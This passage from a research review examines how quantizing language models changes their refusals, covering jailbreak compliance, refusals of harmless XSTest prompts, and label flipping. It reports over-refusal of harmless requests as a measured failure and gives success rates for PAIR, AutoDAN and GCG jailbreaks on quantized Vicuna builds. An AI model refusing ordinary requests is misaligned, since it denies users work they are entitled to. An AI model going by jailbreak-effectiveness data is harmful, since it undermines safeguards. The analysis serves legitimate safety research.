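Quantization might do more damage to the parts of a model that matter most for safety. Kadadekar ranked neurons in the full-precision model by how much their activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and called the top 5% in each tested layer "safety-associated". Banterhearts then measured how much quantization changed each neuron's value on 50 harmful prompts. The safety-associated neurons had 1.39 times as much error as the others on average, and the ratio was above 1 in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

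Part of this could come from how Kadadekar chose the neurons. A neuron whose activity differs greatly between two sets of prompts probably takes large values, and large values tend to have large errors. The measurement used the absolute size of the error, so a neuron could stand out without losing a larger share of its signal than other neurons.

The ratio averaged 1.34 in the builds that Banterhearts classed as dangerous and 1.50 in the rest. Kadadekar concludes that the extra error occurs everywhere, and that neither it nor the refusal direction shows which builds will fail.

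That conclusion is probably too strong for the data. The builds outside the dangerous group had also lost refusals, along with some general quality, so the comparison could show how kinds of failure differ but not what distinguishes a build that keeps its refusals. The Q4_K_M files of the same models would make a better comparison group, since their judged refusal rates hardly changed.

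## Why do some low-bit models refuse more?

Quantization sometimes makes a model refuse more harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original, SmolLM2-1.7B refused more at 8 bits, and Phi-2's judged refusal rate rose at 3 and 2 bits. A model that refuses more may not be safer, because it may also be refusing harmless requests or be too damaged to do what the user asks. Random changes in labels or the rounding error of one particular build can also raise a low refusal rate.

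### More cautious about what?

A model that has become more cautious in general should also refuse more harmless requests. Kaya tested this with XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which are plain questions, and 210 harmless requests written like jailbreaks. The table gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points. The brackets show how many prompts only the quantized build refused, then how many only the original refused.

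| Build | Plain harmless prompts | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | −0.4 (14, 15) | +5.7 (17, 5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 | +1.2 (18, 15) | +4.8 (15, 5) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | −6.4 (11, 27) | −1.0 (8, 10) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | +6.0 (31, 16) | +1.9 (12, 8) |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | +1.2 (21, 18) | −8.6 (3, 21) |
| Qwen3-4B, MXFP4 | +4.8 (26, 14) | −1.4 (10, 13) |

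Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build refused more of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, but no more of the plain ones. The style of the prompts therefore seems to cause the extra refusals. By contrast, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build refused fewer jailbreak-style harmless prompts and complied with slightly more harmful jailbreaks.

The evidence that quantization made Llama refuse more is modest. The 5.7-point rise has a p-value of 0.017, but Kaya did not preregister this comparison or correct it for the number of tests. A Holm correction across the six jailbreak-style results in the table would raise the p-value to about 0.09, and only Qwen3-4B's 8.6-point drop would remain significant.

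A model can refuse more harmful requests because it recognises them better, or because it needs less suspicion before it refuses anything. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests declined) − z(share of harmless requests declined)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ rises when a model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model only becomes more inclined to refuse, it refuses more of both and d′ stays the same.

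On jailbreak-style prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B failed to comply with 55.0% of the harmful requests and refused 9.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.44. The 4-bit build's shares were 65.2% and 15.2%, and its d′ was 1.42. The 4-bit build therefore declined more requests but was no better at separating harmful from harmless ones, which agrees with Kaya's interpretation. These d′ values are rough. Each could be off by about 0.25, and the shares for harmful requests count any incoherent replies as failures to comply.

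Refusal rates on XSTest's safe prompts also moved in both directions among the smaller models that Abbas and colleagues tested. At full precision, these models refused between 2.0% and 45.6% of the prompts. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points (56 prompts), and Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell by 15.2 points (38 prompts).

Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B come from the same family and were quantized with the same 4-bit method. Neither changed much on AdvBench, because both already refused more than 90% of its requests. This left Qwen2.5-0.5B little room to refuse more. Qwen2.5-1.5B may even have improved, since it still refused 99% of the harmful requests while refusing far fewer harmless ones. SmolLM2-360M refused fewer of both the harmful and harmless requests, which is consistent with a general loss of caution.

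These XSTest results depend on WildGuard alone. It agreed with the human label on seven of the eight annotated XSTest replies it had judged, which is too small a sample to estimate its error rate.

### Unable to do what the user asks

Many jailbreaks are complicated prompts that may ask a model to play a character, follow invented rules and answer a question hidden in the story. A model damaged by quantization might lose track of these instructions and fail to produce the harmful content, even though it is no more likely to refuse.

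This explanation doesn't fit Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build well. The build lost 0.038 in log-likelihood per token on ordinary replies, about a quarter of what the 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B lost, yet it had the largest drop in compliance. On a sample of 150 prompts, Kaya measured a drop of 10.7 points at both the original limit on reply length and three times that limit, so the build was not just taking longer to reach the harmful part.

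Direct requests are a better test because they contain no complicated instructions for the model to lose track of. When Kaya sent 562 direct harmful requests without supplying any opening words, the original Llama complied with 6.4% and the 4-bit build with 4.4%. Fifteen requests got a harmful reply only from the original and four only from the 4-bit build, a difference that isn't significant after correction. The MXFP4 build complied with 1.4%, and its drop from the original is significant after correction. In that comparison, 29 requests got a harmful reply only from the original and one only from the MXFP4 build.

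SORRY-Bench gives a similar result. The 4-bit build complied with the benchmark's requests 5.0 points less often than the original did, and the drop was about as large for requests in their basic wording as for reworded versions. The estimated difference between the two drops was 1.0 point, but the interval runs from −5.6 to 7.9, so a moderate difference is possible.

The build could apparently still do the task, because its drop in compliance nearly disappeared when Kaya supplied the words "Sure, here is". A build that couldn't follow the jailbreak prompts should have kept failing. The comparison isn't perfect, because the supplied words also made the original model comply more often.

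Older work gives more support to the idea that quantization interferes with complicated attacks. In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) tested Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model, with 56 harmful questions on seven topics at eight levels of severity. They sent each question plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak, and people judged whether the attack succeeded.

Three of the jailbreaks adapt a prompt to a particular model. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works, AutoDAN evolves prompts by trial and selection, and GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. The researchers ran these attacks directly on the AWQ build. They also ran transferred attacks, in which they sent the AWQ and GPTQ builds the prompts developed against the original model. The table gives success rates.

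| Attack | Original | AWQ, attack developed on AWQ | AWQ, transferred | GPTQ, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |

The quantized models resisted transferred attack prompts much better than the original model did. Much of that resistance disappeared when the researchers developed the attacks directly on the AWQ build. A build too damaged to follow a PAIR or AutoDAN prompt would have resisted the new prompts too, so the transferred prompts seem to have failed largely because the researchers had fitted them to slightly different weights.

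Some of the fall also comes from how the prompts are selected. The attack methods keep the prompts that work on the original model, so almost all of them succeed at first, and any change to the model will mostly turn successes into failures. Kaya's jailbreak prompts were not fitted to Llama-3.2-3B in this way, so a poor fit between prompt and weights can't explain that model's drop in compliance.

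The quantized Vicuna models looked more vulnerable to the plain questions. People judged that the attack succeeded in 33.9% of the original model's replies, compared with 44.6% for AWQ and 39.3% for GPTQ. With 56 questions, AWQ's increase amounts to six replies, which is too few to rule out chance. A GPT judge found only one more fully compliant reply from AWQ than from the original.

The judge's ratings also differed from human ratings on one of the transferred attacks. For GCG on the AWQ build, the judge's full-compliance rate rose from 41.1% to 62.5%, while the human-rated success rate fell by half. Belkhiter and colleagues' results are therefore an early sign that the kind of prompt matters, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

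### Nonsense that passes for safety

Lost ability is a more plausible explanation for higher refusal rates at 2 bits. Banterhearts suggests that Phi-2's judged refusal rate rose to 79.1% in the Q2_K file because the judge mistook garbled replies for refusals. The replies that matched the refusal keywords also became 46 tokens shorter on average, whereas they became longer in most of the badly affected builds. Banterhearts interprets the shortening as a possible collapse of the output.

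Phi-2's score on a separate test of social bias improved from 84.8% to 99.0% in the same file. The test is multiple-choice and counts every answer but the stereotyped one as a pass, even "unknown". A model can therefore get a nearly perfect score by failing to choose an answer. Two safety measures improved together in a heavily compressed model, but a model that had stopped giving usable replies could produce both results.

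Llama-3.2-3B's Q2_K file produced more keyword refusals, but it didn't refuse everything. Its bias score fell from 96.5% to 78.8%, which means it gave the stereotyped answer to about 42 of the 198 harmless questions.

That model may not have refused more often. If the judge was right to count all of its replies as refusals, the keyword list missed about 52 of the original's 220 refusals but only about 16 of the Q2_K file's. The list doesn't match "I can't", so a small change in wording could raise the count without any new refusals. But the judge was lenient, and it had already scored the full-precision model at 100%, so it couldn't have detected a rise.

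### Labels that flip both ways

Random changes can also raise a refusal rate, if the rate is low to begin with. Suppose that a model refuses a share r of requests, and that quantization reverses the same share f of its refusals and of its other replies. The new refusal rate is

r′ = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)f

so the change is

r′ − r = f(1 − 2r)

Suppose f is 10%, so that quantization turns 10% of refusals into compliant answers and 10% of compliant answers into refusals. Every refusal rate would then move towards 50%. A model that refused 20% of requests would lose 2 points of refusals and gain 8, ending at 26%. A model that refused 95% would lose 9.5 points and gain 0.5, ending at 86%. Quantization would seem to make the first model safer and the second less safe, although it flipped both models' responses at the same rate.

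Abbas and colleagues report each model's original refusal rate on AdvBench and the share of labels that changed at 4 bits, so we can check whether real models behave this way. If all labels were equally likely to flip, f would equal the share that changed. The predicted shifts below come from the formula.

| Model | Original refusal rate | Labels changed | Predicted shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
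| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.2% | 2.7% | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 4.8% | 4.4% | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 14.4% | 11.0% | +7.8 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63.1% | 28.1% | −7.4 | −18.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90.6% | 17.7% | −14.4 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91.5% | 5.2% | −4.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.3% | 0.8% | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 0.8% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The formula correctly predicts whether refusals rise or fall in five of the eight models, but it fails in the cases that matter most for explaining extra refusals. Of the three models that rarely refused to begin with, only TinyLlama refused more, by six prompts. SmolLM2-135M lost about 22 of its 25 refusals and gained one, whereas random flipping would have added many more than it removed.

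The assumption of equal shares is probably wrong for small errors. A model that refuses 5% of requests doesn't necessarily have more borderline requests on one side of the boundary than on the other. In Kaya's 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, 9.6% of the labels changed under a forced start. If the shares had been equal, the rate of harmful replies would have risen by 6.1 points, but it rose by only 0.7.

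The formula also doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks after quantization. The original model complied with 45.0% of them, close to half, and 67 of the 400 labels changed after quantization. If those changes had been random, compliance would have risen by about 1.7 percentage points. Instead, 54 prompts stopped getting a compliant reply and only 13 started getting one.

Random flipping could, however, explain the build's extra refusals of harmless requests. The original refused only 20 of the 210 jailbreak-style prompts, so random flips would add many more refusals than they removed. With 22 labels changed, the formula predicts a rise of 8.5 points, more than the 5.7 that Kaya measured. This weakens the case for general caution. But random flipping should make nearly every model refuse more harmless prompts, since all the originals refused well under half of them.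 Such refusals rose in only seven of the twelve results in Kaya's table above.

### The error in one build

The rounding error in a particular build causes the change in behaviour that caution and lost ability only describe. It might make one build more cautious and another build of the same model less so.

On XSTest's harmless prompts, the ordinary 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B had a refusal rate 6.4 percentage points lower than the original's, while the MXFP4 build's was 6.0 points higher. Neither result is significant after correction for six tests, but their 95% intervals don't overlap (−11.2 to −1.6 and +0.8 to +11.2). If damage always made this model more cautious, both builds would have refused more. A simple loss of ability would also have moved both in the same direction, unless the direction depended on the amount of damage.

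Kaya's experiments with altered rounding errors support the same conclusion for harmful requests. Reversing the sign of Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error removed its drop in compliance. SmolLM2-1.7B also refused more than the original model at 8 bits but less at 4 bits.

Llama-3.2-3B may still have a tendency to refuse more when quantized. Its ordinary 4-bit and MXFP4 builds both complied with fewer jailbreaks and refused more of the harmless lookalikes, although their rounding errors were almost unrelated. Its GPTQ build also complied less often. The AWQ and Q4_K_M builds showed no significant change, so any such tendency isn't enough by itself to make every quantized build refuse more.

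### How to tell the explanations apart

A refusal rate on harmful requests can't separate these explanations, because all of them can raise it. They predict different results on other tests.

| Test | If the model is more cautious | If the model is less able | If labels flip at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | More refusals | More failed or incoherent replies | More refusals, because the original refuses few |
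| Direct harmful requests | More refusals, if there is room for them | Less change than on jailbreaks | Fewer refusals, if the original refuses most |
| Jailbreaks with a compliant opening supplied | Much of the lost compliance returns | Compliance stays low | Compliance moves towards 50% |

The harmless requests should match the styles of the harmful ones. If Kaya had used only XSTest, Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build would have looked no more cautious than the original. Abbas and colleagues used WildGuard to label replies to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which contrast with its safe ones, but did not analyse the results. Comparing replies to the safe and unsafe prompts would show whether Qwen2.5-0.5B, which refused many more safe prompts, had also become worse at distinguishing the two.

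Kadadekar uses "over-refusal" differently, for builds that refuse more while their quality falls. A build can meet that definition without being tested on harmless requests, so the label doesn't show whether it refuses ordinary questions.

Incoherent replies need their own label on every set of prompts. Kaya's judge had one for harmful requests, but an incoherent reply still lowers the compliance rate just as a refusal does. For harmless requests, the only labels were compliance, partial refusal and refusal, so incoherent replies had to get one of those. Kaya has released the judge's label for each prompt, so anyone could count how many of the 54 jailbreaks that stopped working on Llama-3.2-3B got an incoherent reply.

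Direct requests and jailbreaks should ask for the same harmful content, as SORRY-Bench's basic and reworded versions do. Otherwise a difference in refusal rates between them could come from the topics. The refusal rate on direct requests also has to start far enough from 0% and 100% that it can rise or fall.

To find out whether one build's rounding error causes the extra refusals, a researcher has to repeat these tests on at least one more build of the same model at the same width. If the extra refusals disappear in a build made with a different quantization method, they came from the first build's rounding error and not from the bit width.
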